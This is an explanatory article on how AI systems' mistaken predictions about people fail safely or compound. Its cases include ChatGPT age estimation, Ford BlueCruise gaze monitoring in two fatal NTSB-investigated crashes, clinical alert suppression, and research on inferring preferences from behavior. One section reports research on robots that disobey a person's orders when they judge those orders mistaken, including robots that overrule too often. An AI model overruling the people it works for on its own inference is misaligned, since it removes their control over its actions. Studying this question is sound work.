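# When mistaken predictions of human behavior by AI fail safely and when they fail badly

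## How AI systems predict their users, and what counts as a safe failure

Many AI systems act on predictions about their users, such as how old they are, what they want, whether they are paying attention and what they will do next. Some of these predictions are wrong, and the harm they cause varies widely. When ChatGPT began to estimate its users' ages, TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* that some adults had been placed in the restricted settings meant for teenagers. They could get their old settings back by proving their age. In San Antonio in February 2024, a Ford was steering itself along a highway while its driver looked mostly at the car's central screen. The car's monitoring software rated the driver as attentive. The Ford hit a stationary car and killed the person in it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates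 transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

Both systems drew a false conclusion about a person from indirect signs. What differed was everything that came after the conclusion.

### The prediction cycle

A system's human model is whatever the system uses to predict what a person will do, what they want, or what they are paying attention to. The system takes in a signal, infers something about the person, and acts on that inference. Sometimes the person's response, or the lack of one, then changes the model that makes the next inference.

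Ford's BlueCruise is a partial driving automation system, or Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. The car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road, spot hazards and take over when the automation fails. Safety depends on the driver paying attention, so the car has to estimate whether they are. According to the NTSB, a camera on the steering column records the driver's gaze and head position. The system uses these as a proxy for attention, which no camera can record directly. If the driver looks away from the road ahead for more than five seconds, the software infers distraction and gives a visual warning, sometimes with a chime, followed by more urgent alerts and finally braking. Looking back at the road restarts the timer but does not change the five-second threshold.

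Hospitals use clinical decision support software. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* describes the traditional kind as matching a patient's characteristics against a store of clinical knowledge and giving the clinician an assessment or recommendation. This often appears as an alert on the screen. *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* (Chen, Chokshi and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that also predicts the clinician's behavior. Software at their hospital reminded doctors to offer the shingles vaccine, but doctors mostly ignored it. Over about two years, they reacted in some way to 16% of the alerts and ordered the vaccine after 5%. Individual doctors' reaction rates ranged from 0% to 92%.

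The team trained a model on each clinician's history with the alert, specialty and recent workload, as well as facts about the patient (the signal). The model estimated how likely the clinician was to respond (the inference), and the software suppressed the alerts with the lowest scores (the action). Clinicians responded to or ignored the remaining alerts, and the software retrained the model daily on the previous day's records (the update). In a six-week pilot, with the model on in alternate weeks, weekly alerts fell from about 6,124 to 3,541, while weekly vaccine orders went from 331 to 326, a difference that chance could easily explain. But three weeks in each condition is thin evidence that suppressing alerts did not reduce orders. The model also predicts only whether clinicians will respond, and they may habitually ignore reminders for patients who need the vaccine.

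A chatbot can go through the same steps using only text and account records. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the age system estimates a user's age from topics and times of use, can turn on protections for teenagers based on that estimate, and stops predicting once the user proves their age. Chatbots make most of their inferences without notifying the user. *IP-Dialog* (2025), a benchmark for personalized dialogue, splits the process into inferring the user's relevant attributes from earlier conversations and then using them to shape the reply. If a user's past chats suggest a student with little money, for example, the chatbot might answer a question about laptops with a list of cheap ones. The user's follow-up question about that list then joins the history used for the next inference, so the prediction changes its own evidence even without retraining.

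It is harder to tell whether a language model represents its user. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained probes (simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity) to recover users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B, a model made by Meta. The probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared them with a classifier that used no language model, only the frequencies of words and short strings of letters. That classifier scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The wording of the conversations contained the clues, so the probes' success cannot show whether the model represents its user. This matters less for tracing an error, because a reply that treats a professor as a schoolchild does the same damage whether or not the model has an internal variable for "schoolchild".

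### What a system learns and what its designers assume

The hospital model learned its predictions from each clinician's record. The Ford's designers chose the five seconds, which apply to every driver. A wrong prediction learned about one person may fade as that person supplies more evidence, provided the evidence reaches the model, but a wrong assumption built in by designers stays until somebody edits it.

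Few systems are purely learned or purely based on assumptions. Chen and colleagues' model learned to rank alerts by the chance of a response, but the team decided with clinical staff to suppress the bottom half. An assumption like this can go unnoticed in a system described as learned.

Much clinical decision support involves no machine learning. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* and *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* both report that most systems are rule-based. A typical rule might show a warning when two particular drugs are on the same patient's list. Such a rule depends on a prediction that the doctor has overlooked something and will read the warning, and this prediction can fail just as a learned one can. It seems to fail often. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision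 Support* found that only 7.3% of the medication alerts it examined were clinically appropriate. Rules are also useful cases because they are simple. If doctors' behavior drifts over the years while the rule stays fixed, the drift must come from the doctors or their surroundings.

It is hard to interpret a doctor's override, a decision to go ahead despite a warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, reports average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, and reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a known exception as easily as inattention. A system that treats every override as proof of a careless doctor or a useless warning therefore adds another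 assumption about people to the ones it started with.

### The noisily rational model of choice

One assumption of this kind is so common in AI research that it has its own formula. Researchers often want to infer what a person wants from what the person does, and for that they need a rule connecting the two. The usual rule treats people as noisily rational (or "Boltzmann-rational"): they tend to pick the better option, with some randomness. In symbols,

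P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a)).

P(a) is the probability that the person takes action a, and Q(a) is how good that action is by the person's own standards. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) traces the model through psychology, economics and AI, and recent work such as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) still uses it.

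With two options, A and B, the formula becomes

P(A) = exp(βQ(A)) / [exp(βQ(A)) + exp(βQ(B))].

Say a doctor sees a warning, and heeding it is worth 2 to the doctor while dismissing it is worth 1. With β = 0, the doctor heeds it half the time. With β = 1, the probability of heeding it is e² / (e² + e¹), about 73%. With β = 3, it is about 95%.

Problems start when a system runs the formula backwards to infer what people prefer from what they choose. Suppose the software starts out considering it equally likely that the doctor prefers to dismiss a warning or to heed it, and assumes a gap of 1 either way. The doctor then dismisses one warning. If the designers set β = 1, the software should assign a 73% probability to the doctor preferring to dismiss. If they set β = 3, it should assign 95%. After three dismissals in a row, the figures are 95% and more than 99.9%. If designers overestimate how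 reliably people choose what they prefer, the software will therefore become nearly certain about what someone wants after the same few slips.

Designers do not always choose β deliberately. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) covers training AI systems, including chatbots, on people's judgments of their outputs, and notes that the common version of the choice model implicitly sets β = 1. This matters little for a single judge, because doubling every Q and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. For several judges with one shared set of values, it means assuming that all of them are equally reliable.

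A deeper problem is that the model allows people to err only at random. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) lists some of the systematic biases that behavioral economists have documented, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism. A model is misspecified if it cannot describe the person correctly however much data it gets. In an essay on inferring values from behavior, Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. They simulated an observer that assumed noisily rational choice. After six days of watching Alice put the work off, the observer was very confident that she did not care about the paper. When she finished it on the final day, the observer attributed all her behavior to noise and returned roughly to its initial beliefs. A second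 observer, whose model also allowed for people who give too much weight to immediate costs, never became confident that Alice did not care.

Accurate predictions might not expose such a mistake. In another of their examples, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks will be right 99% of the time but will miss the goal that explains why the person did the work.

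The model is simple, and it can use many kinds of behavior as evidence. Jeon and colleagues show that even switching a robot off can count as a choice between "off" and "let it continue", from which the robot can infer that its planned action was bad. But the inference works only if the designers have correctly listed the person's options. A driver who does not brake may have judged braking unnecessary, or may never have seen the obstacle, and in the second case there was no choice to interpret. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues more broadly that noisy rationality cannot cover all the ways people fall short of the best choice, and calls for richer models.

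### Safe failures and compounding failures

No model of human behavior will be perfect, so the consequences of its failures deserve as much attention as their frequency. In its risk management framework, NIST, the US standards agency, asks that an AI system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits" (*MEASURE-2.6*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools). For predictions about people, a safe failure is an error that does limited harm and that somebody can notice and correct with modest effort. A compounding failure is an error that makes later errors more likely or larger.

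How much harm a mistaken prediction does is separate from whether it leads to more mistakes. A crash can be catastrophic without making the next prediction any worse. A chatbot that takes an expert for a beginner may give simple answers, get simple follow-up questions, and count those as further signs of a beginner. That error compounds, though the only harm may be a dull conversation. Whether harm counts as modest also depends on who is affected. Some of the adults in TechRadar's report objected that clearing up the mistake about their age invaded their privacy.

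Both definitions deliberately leave out how often a system is wrong. For example, two driver-monitoring systems might each make 10,000 judgments. A needless alert to an attentive driver does 1 unit of harm, and failing to alert a distracted driver does 100 on average.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgments | 200 (2%) | 800 (8%) |
| Needless alerts | 100 | 780 |
| Distracted drivers missed | 100 | 20 |
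| Total harm | 10,100 | 2,780 |

System A is right 98% of the time but does more than three times as much harm as the other system. A would be the better system if a miss were less than 8.5 times as bad as a needless alert.

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) reaches a related conclusion about software that advises people. The software's accuracy helps the team only when the person is likely to rely on its advice, so training it to be accurate in every case can make the team perform worse.

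The invented example also assumes that the harm of each error stays constant, but 780 needless alerts may teach drivers to disregard the alerts that matter. Hospital staff call this alert fatigue, and it was the reason Chen and colleagues set out to suppress reminders. One drawback of suppressing an alert is that nobody can measure how the doctor would have responded to it.

An error rate, then, leaves most of what matters about a particular error open. Six questions get closer to it:

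- Is the error visible, and to whom? A driver, a manufacturer and the people in the car ahead are in very different positions to see it.
- Which way does it fall? Software can err toward treating an attentive driver as distracted, or toward the reverse.
- Is there time to correct it before the harm occurs?
- Can anyone undo the action afterwards?
- Does the error feed on itself, by changing either the person's behavior or the data behind the next prediction?
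- How many people share it? A mistaken guess about one doctor's habits affects that doctor's patients, while a mistaken constant in a car's software goes out with every car that runs it.

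## When a small error about a person stays small

A system that infers what people want always starts from a slightly mistaken model of how they choose. Sometimes the resulting error in its conclusion is about as small as the original mistake, but sometimes it is much larger, and the system becomes confident of nearly the opposite of the truth. Researchers have worked out which mistakes stay small and which grow, at least in simplified settings.

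### From behavior to preferences

Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. They represent what a person wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation and depends on unknown parameters θ. For a commuter, θ might be how much they value saving a minute and saving a dollar. The human model gives the probability of each action for every possible θ. A common method, maximum likelihood estimation, picks the θ that makes the person's observed actions most probable.

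Whether a small error about a person stays small depends on the AI's model of the person as much as on the actions. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches the eye, without noticing a cheaper pack that holds more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. Watching for longer does not help, because a shopper who overlooks the cheaper pack will keep buying the expensive one.

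*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that many combinations of preferences and a model of how people act on them fit the same behavior, and that favoring the simplest combination does not single out the right one. The paper proposes collecting behavior on tasks where researchers already know what the person wants, then training a system to infer preferences directly from behavior. This avoids assuming a particular human model, but it does assume that people behave on the known tasks as they do elsewhere.

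### How far a nearly correct model can mislead

Hong and colleagues asked whether a nearly correct human model guarantees a nearly correct inference. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behavior. For a given situation, this is the log of each action's real probability minus the log of the probability the model gave it, averaged over the actions the person takes. It is zero when the model's probabilities all match the real ones.

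Their first result concerns actions on a continuous scale, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, yet for whom the system's squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. Each observed action is the one this person was most likely to take, so the error is not due to unlucky data.

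In one example, actions and a preference parameter θ both run from 0 to 1. People with a high θ prefer high actions, and people with a low θ prefer low ones. A person with θ near 0 might behave exactly as the model predicts, except that they greatly overvalue a very narrow range of actions around 1. If the range is narrow enough, the person rarely chooses an action in it, and the model's predictions are almost perfect. But if the only action the system sees is 1, it will wrongly infer that θ is close to 1.

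The case is adversarial because the person's quirk is chosen after the data is known, so that it falls exactly on the action the system observed. Nearly identical actions remain as unlikely as before, whereas real habits don't depend on which actions a system has observed.

The second result rules out such cases with an extra condition, and then bounds the error:

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)].

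Here θ* is what the person wants and θ̃ is what the system infers, so the left side is the squared error, averaged over the data the person might produce. On the right, π* is the person's real behavior and π̃ is the model's prediction of it. The KL divergence is an average over the situations the person gets into, so errors about situations that never arise don't increase it.

The constant c comes from the extra condition, strong log-concavity. This condition requires the log of any action's probability, plotted against θ, to bend downward everywhere by at least c, so the curve can have only one peak. Hong and colleagues' intuition is that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. Their counterexample is a small grid in which moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not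 when θ is between 4 and 6. Someone who moves up might have a low θ or a high one, and a slight change in the model could shift the estimate from one to the other.

The bound is easy to derive when there is plenty of data. At the true θ, the model fits the person's actions worse than a perfect model would, by exactly the KL divergence. The system infers θ̃ because the model fits best there. No model can fit better than a perfect one, so the fit at θ̃ is better than the fit at the true θ by at most the KL divergence. If the true θ is a distance d from θ̃, strong log-concavity means that its fit is worse by at least (c/2)d², so (c/2)d² cannot exceed the KL divergence.

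As before, heeding a warning is worth 1 more to a doctor than dismissing it. Software that assumes β = 1 predicts that the doctor will heed 73% of warnings, but this doctor is more consistent and heeds 80%. The KL divergence is about 0.013. From the 80%, the software infers a difference of 1.39 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.15. If the software is limited to differences between −1.5 and 1.5, c is about 0.149 and the bound is 0.17, close to the real error. If the range includes differences as large as 4.6, at which the software would predict that the doctor heeds 99% of warnings, c drops below 0.01 and the bound rises above 2.5, because people who nearly always make the same choice reveal little about how strongly they prefer it.

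Hong and colleagues first tested the result with simulated people. In small grid worlds, a simulated person could cross a field with pools of lava to reach a distant goal or settle for a nearer, less valuable one. The system had to infer the value of the distant goal. Some of these people underestimated their chance of slipping off course, and others gave too little weight to the future. In a spacecraft landing game, the system had to infer the location of the landing pad from pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the error in the system's model of the person.

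They then collected games from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true person. As they changed the human model from near-perfect play toward this imitation, the system's estimate of the landing site became steadily more accurate. This is encouraging, but the system had only one number to infer, and the "person" was a blend of ten.

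Better prediction does not always mean better inference, because the bound sets only the maximum error, and the actual error can vary below it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example with two possible goals and three actions, x, y and z. People with the first goal take x twice and y once. People with the second take y twice and z four times. One model makes y equally likely under both goals. Another makes y twice as likely under the second goal, but underestimates z. The first model assigns the nine actions four times the probability that the second does, but the second is better at identifying goals. It assigns a 14.8% probability to the correct goals for all nine actions, against 12.5% for the first. The first model predicts z better, but z reveals the goal under either model. Only y is ambiguous, and under the first model it provides no information about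 the goal.

The same thing may have happened with real people. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 online participants, some of whom knew that a learner would study their moves. A program that assumed these participants were teaching predicted their moves better than one that assumed they were just collecting points. But it was no better at inferring which moves earned points, and if anything slightly worse.

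### Which human models tolerate error

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are less optimistic than Hong and colleagues. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they object that strong log-concavity is opaque and may not hold in practice. They add that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, whereas Hong and colleagues assume a single best one. They also reject the way Hong and colleagues measure the distance between reward functions. Doubling every number in a reward function leaves the person's preferences unchanged, but the measure can place the new function far from the original. It also treats two reward functions as close if their numbers are all tiny, even when they have opposite signs and so rank everything in opposite orders.

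The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) instead tests whether the inferred reward function recommends the same behavior as the true one. Of the three common models of human choice it covers, noisy rationality tolerates the most error. If a system only needs to know the person's best course of action, it can safely assume noisy rationality about anyone who takes the best action more often than any other and takes every action sometimes. Alice, the procrastinator in Steinhardt and Evans's essay, does not fit this description, because on most days her most likely action was to put off the paper. If the system also needs to rank all the other courses of action correctly, it can get β wrong but nothing else. A model that assumes perfectly rational choices tolerates no error. The third model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that people seek reward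 while keeping their actions as random as they can, and its tolerance lies between the other two.

None of the three is robust to a wrong discount rate, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step of delay. According to the 2024 paper, even a tiny error in this rate can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a reward function gives 950 points for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a discount rate of 0.95, the later loss is worth 950 at the time of entry, so the two cancel and have no effect on behavior. A system that assumes 0.95 cannot tell whether this pair belongs in the person's reward function. If it wrongly includes the pair and the person's real rate is 0.96, the pair is worth −10 at entry. That could outweigh real preferences worth 1 or 2, and the system would steer the person away from a good room.

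Hong and colleagues, by contrast, show that the effect of a wrong discount rate is at most proportional to the size of the error. The two results are compatible because they assume different sets of possible reward functions. In Hong and colleagues' grid worlds, only the value of the goal is unknown, so there are no hidden bonuses or penalties. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, but acknowledge that a narrower range could remove some of the problem if it still includes the true function. A system that knows what a person might care about and only has to estimate how much is therefore safer than one that has to discover both.

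Even there, most of the reassurance comes from the simulations. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, an assumed discount rate of 0.98 and a real one of 0.97, Hong and colleagues' formula allows a KL divergence of up to 500, which is far too loose a bound to guarantee anything useful.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, for a very wide class of human models, arbitrarily small changes in the observed behavior can produce large errors in the inferred reward. This result is less serious than it sounds, because their measure of error ignores how strong a preference is. Someone who faintly prefers tea and someone who faintly prefers coffee will order almost the same drinks over a year, so a few miscounted orders can reverse the inferred preference. The measure counts this reversal as the largest possible error, but a person who barely cares which drink arrives would hardly notice it.

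### Mistakes about the options a person had

A system can understand how a person chooses and still be wrong about which options the person considered, as the robot was in the peanut example. Freedman and colleagues compare the options a person considered with the options a robot assumes they considered. If the person picks something that is not on the robot's list, the mismatch is obvious, and they recommend that the robot return to a safe default. The cases are harder when the person's choice is on both lists.

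Some of these errors cancel out on average. Suppose a driver prefers the coast road to both the motorway and the mountain road, and takes it. A navigation system's later suggestions are worth 8 to the driver if the system assumes the driver considered all three roads, and 6 if it assumes the driver considered only the coast road and the motorway. Assuming three roads when the driver considered two therefore makes the suggestions better by 2, and the opposite mistake makes them worse by 2. If both mistakes are equally likely, the average loss is zero.

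Freedman and colleagues prove this in general, on two conditions. The person must make the same choice from the list of options they actually have as from the list the AI assumes. And for any two lists, the person having the first while the AI assumes the second must be as likely as the reverse. The second condition is demanding, because designers who tend to forget options will keep making the same kind of mistake, and their errors won't cancel out.

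The worst errors happen when the robot's list of options includes better ones that the person never had and leaves out worse ones that the person rejected. Suppose a driver dislikes tolls, but roadworks have closed every road except two, with tolls of $3 and $4. The driver takes the $3 road. The navigation system has no data on the roadworks or the $4 road, and assumes the choice was between tolls of $3, $1 and $0. It starts with equal probabilities that each dollar of toll is worth −1 or +1 to the driver, perhaps because some drivers associate tolls with better roads. With β = 1, the system should assign a 73% probability to the driver disliking tolls, based on the real options, but the options it assumes lead it to assign a 96% probability to the driver liking them.

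In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, a robot watched a person's route and then crossed grids containing lava. They ran 24 trials for each type of error, and the median loss was zero for every type. But when the robot's list had both faults, the average loss was 2.06 and the largest was 24.7. For the two types of error with only one of the faults, the largest loss was about 1.6.

They suggest that designers err on the side of assuming too many options. In the toll example, adding the $4 road to the system's list would lower its confidence in the wrong conclusion only from 96% to 88%. The advice also fell short in one of their own tests. A simulated person took "goal" to mean the place where the trip had to end, so they never considered a route that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. The robot's list contained every route the person considered and one more, but the robot was still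 badly wrong about the person's preferences.

A person's blind spot does less damage when the system's model of that person includes it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives the example of an evaluator who misses a security hole in code. If the system correctly models what the evaluator believes, it can sometimes still infer from the feedback what the evaluator wants.

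### A robot that may obey or disobey

These errors matter most when a system uses its inference to overrule somebody. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person and a robot that share a goal, which only the person knows. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. An action's value is a sum of its features, such as a route's time and cost, weighted by θ. The person is noisily rational, so some orders are mistakes. What happens in one round does not affect the next.

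A robot that always obeys repeats all of the person's mistakes. A robot can instead estimate θ from all the orders so far and take the action its estimate ranks highest. Milli and colleagues call the extra value it gains, compared with obeying, its autonomy advantage. If the robot's model is correct and it uses the average of its beliefs about θ, this advantage is never negative. It is zero in every round only if the robot always obeys, which is the best policy only for a person who never errs. The more erratic the person, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, but the longer it takes to build up.

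Suppose the robot's β is wrong. If it uses maximum likelihood, its actions do not change. A robot that assumes twice the true β will infer weights half as large, perhaps 2 and 1 instead of 4 and 2, because halving every value offsets the doubled β. The same action is still best. With the doctor who heeded 80% of warnings, the software likewise misjudged the strength of the preference but not its direction.

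A robot loses this protection if it starts with assumptions about how large the weights should be. The software that became nearly certain of a doctor's preference after three dismissals had assumed a difference of exactly 1 either way, which is why β mattered so much there. The strength of a preference also matters when a system has to weigh it against a fixed downside, such as the nuisance of an interruption.

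*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a similarly mild error in a scheme for paying people to label data. The scheme assumes that labelers' effort rises with their bonus at a certain rate. In simulations, labelers did respond to the bonus but put in only 25% to 75% of the predicted effort. The scheme still produced more precise estimates than methods that ignored incentives.

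Leaving a feature out is more serious. The robot will follow an order only if some set of weights on its features would make that action the best one. Suppose it considers only time and cost, and there are three routes: 20 minutes for $2, 30 minutes for $3 and 40 minutes for $4. The person orders the middle one because it has a view of the sea. If the weights favor saving time and money, the first route is best, and if they favor spending more of both, the third is. No weights make the middle route the single best, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and overrules it. It could explain the order if its features included scenery.

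In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too much, and some did worse than if they had always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features had more ways to explain an order, so they obeyed more than robots with the correct features. They still gained from their autonomy and, with enough orders, reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err toward including too many features.

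The standard simulation had ten actions and ten features, with weights and features drawn from a normal distribution. Milli and colleagues set β to 2, but they divide by β instead of multiplying, so this equals 0.5 on the scale where a larger β means more reliable choice. At that setting, a person choosing between two actions whose values differ by 3 would order the better one about 82% of the time.

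They also propose a trial period to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders, and for each one it also works out what it would have done if that had been the only order it had ever received. A maximum-likelihood robot with a complete list of features should follow nearly every order judged this way, because it obeys a single order whenever any weights could justify the action. If the robot would have followed nearly all ten, it begins acting on its own estimates. Otherwise, it treats its model as poor and keeps obeying. In the simulations, this rule helped robots with missing features and did not hurt the others after the trial ended.

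The rule can catch only large gaps. With ten actions to choose from, nine features are enough to make every action the best under some set of weights, so a robot missing one of its ten features should pass the trial. The rule also judges only once, after ten orders, whether the model fits, whereas other methods keep estimating how well it fits during an interaction.

### New environments and changing preferences

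These models are all simplified, and most of the people in them are simulated, with preferences that have a simple mathematical form. Even when the inferred reward is nearly right, the harm depends on where the system uses it. Hong and colleagues bound the error in θ and not the resulting harm, because in some environments a small error in the reward leads to a large loss.

For example, a travel assistant might infer that a minute saved is worth 1.05 units to someone when it is really worth 1. On the daily commute, a faster route saves 10 minutes but adds 14 units of discomfort. The assistant correctly rejects it, avoiding a loss of 4. On a long trip, another route saves 200 minutes and adds 205 units of discomfort. The assistant values the saving at 210 and takes the route, which leaves the person worse off by 5. The same 5% error was harmless on the commute, and repeating that commute would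 never have led to a bad decision that exposed it.

This problem remains even when the human model is correct. A person's behavior can leave parts of their reward function undetermined. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that under the standard models, this ambiguity is harmless in the environment where the system learned the reward function, but is not guaranteed to be harmless in a new one.

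People may also still be finding out what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies an assistant that acts for such a person. In each round the person suggests an option, the assistant chooses one, and the person sees how it turns out. Always choosing the option the person has suggested most often works well for somebody who knows what they like and occasionally makes a mistake. But someone who is still learning may have bad luck with the better option at first and start suggesting the worse one. Chan and colleagues prove that the assistant can then keep choosing the worse option forever, so the person never gets the experience that would correct their first impression. An assistant that allowed for learning would try the neglected option from time to time so that the person could find out what it was like.

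## How a car can mistake a glance for attention

An assistant that misjudges what someone likes may never let them try the better option, so the mistake goes uncorrected. A car's mistake about a driver's attention can persist in a similar way. Ford's BlueCruise warns drivers when its software classifies them as distracted. If the software mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one, it doesn't warn them, and they have one less reason to look up.

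The NTSB investigated two nighttime highway crashes, eight days apart, in which the software made this mistake. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E driving hands-free. In the San Antonio crash described earlier, the Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph. In Philadelphia on March 3, 2024, another Mach-E hit a stopped Hyundai at 72 mph and pushed it into a stopped Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or swerved before impact.

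### From the camera to the warning

The software uses the camera on the steering column to assign the driver's gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument panel, the central screen, a side window or a footwell. It counts the driver as attentive only when the gaze is on the windshield. When the gaze moves to any other zone, a five-second countdown starts.

If it runs out while the driver is looking at the instrument panel, a visual warning appears there. A second warning, with a chime, follows three seconds later if the driver still hasn't looked up. A driver looking anywhere else gets the visual warning and the chime together after the first five seconds.

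A look at the windshield needs to last only 0.2 seconds to reset the countdown. Ford told the NTSB that if the first chime sounds while the driver is looking far from the road, such as at the floor, only a longer look at the road will reset the countdown. This exception is unusual and did not apply in San Antonio.

The countdown measures only the driver's current look away from the road, so earlier looks don't count toward a warning. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds, and repeat this for the whole trip without ever getting a warning. They would spend 96% of the time looking elsewhere and, at 75 mph, travel about 540 feet between glances.

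### The last five seconds in San Antonio

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The monitoring module saved the last five seconds of gaze data, which no federal rule required. Both counts in the table start at zero when the recording begins.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Ford's countdown had run for | Total time looking away |
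|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Screen, 1.4 s | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road, 0.4 s | reset | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Screen, 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road, 0.4 s | reset | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Screen, 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road, 0.2 s | reset | 4.0 s |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but the countdown never got a third of the way to an alert. Even a much stricter limit on single glances would not have triggered one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, recommends that in-car devices not require glances longer than two seconds, and all three looks at the screen were shorter than that.

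The software can register a 0.2-second glance at the road, but a driver probably can't notice a stopped car in that time. The NTSB cites experiments in which people watched short clips of road scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people could usually spot it in less than half a second. When only 1% did, they missed 57% of the hazards. A quiet highway at 9:48 p.m. is more like the second experiment, because drivers don't expect a stopped car. The main clue that the Honda was not moving was that it grew larger in the driver's view, which is hard to see in a fraction of a second.

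The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed, so the driver had missed it for longer than the recording lasted. Separate data sent to Ford show that the car gave two alerts with a chime, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert means that the driver had been looking away continuously for at least five seconds, or eight if a visual warning had come first. The NTSB added two looks of five to eight seconds to the four seconds in the table, and estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. But the first of those looks began at least 34 seconds before the crash, so at least four seconds of it came before the last 30. Within the last 30 seconds, the data establish at least 10 seconds of looking away.

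The monitoring twice caught the kind of long, unbroken look it was designed to detect. But an alert stops when the driver looks back at the road, and three seconds after the second alert, the driver was again looking mostly at the screen.

### How a running total would have judged the same glances

Suppose the software added up the time the driver spent looking away, gave a warning when the total reached three seconds, and reset the total only after two unbroken seconds of looking at the road. In San Antonio, the warning would have come 1.6 seconds before impact, about 175 feet from the Honda. That is probably too late, because in a simulator study that the NTSB cites, drivers who had looked at an in-car display for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard. The software would have correctly detected that the driver was inattentive, but the warning might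 not have prevented the crash. The rule would be more useful if the driver had been alternating like this for some time, but the gaze recording does not go back far enough to show that.

Real tests use a longer window. Euro NCAP, the European program that gives new cars safety ratings, drafted such a test for cars rated from 2026. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2024) counts drivers as distracted if their glances away from the road add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The distraction ends only when the driver has looked at the road long enough to fully take in the situation, which a later version of the protocol sets at two seconds, according to the NTSB. Euro NCAP also counts a single look away as distraction after three to four seconds, compared with Ford's five.

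If a driver kept repeating the pattern of those last five seconds, Ford's countdown would never produce an alert, while the 10-second rule would produce one after 12.4 seconds. It is less clear whether the 10-second rule would have warned the San Antonio driver in time. The driver looked away for at least five seconds before the second alert and for four of the last five seconds, at least nine seconds in total. Nobody knows where the driver looked during the three seconds between that alert and the start of the recording. One more second of looking away would have brought the total to 10 just before the impact, but a two-second look at the road would have reset the total to zero.

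A running total of every look away from the windshield will sometimes count careful driving as distraction, because drivers have to check their mirrors and speed. Euro NCAP allows manufacturers to treat these checks differently from looks at a screen, and requires that drivers find the system acceptable in everyday use.

Euro NCAP also rewards a response that works without judging whether the driver is distracted. Within one second of the driver looking away from the road, the car switches its collision warning or emergency braking to a more sensitive setting, which reacts at least 0.2 seconds earlier. The setting stays on for at least a second after the driver looks back. In San Antonio, it would have been on for about the last four seconds, because none of the driver's looks at the road lasted a full second. A wrong judgment about attention could not have switched it off, but it would probably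 not have helped, because the car's sensors never identified the Honda as a hazard.

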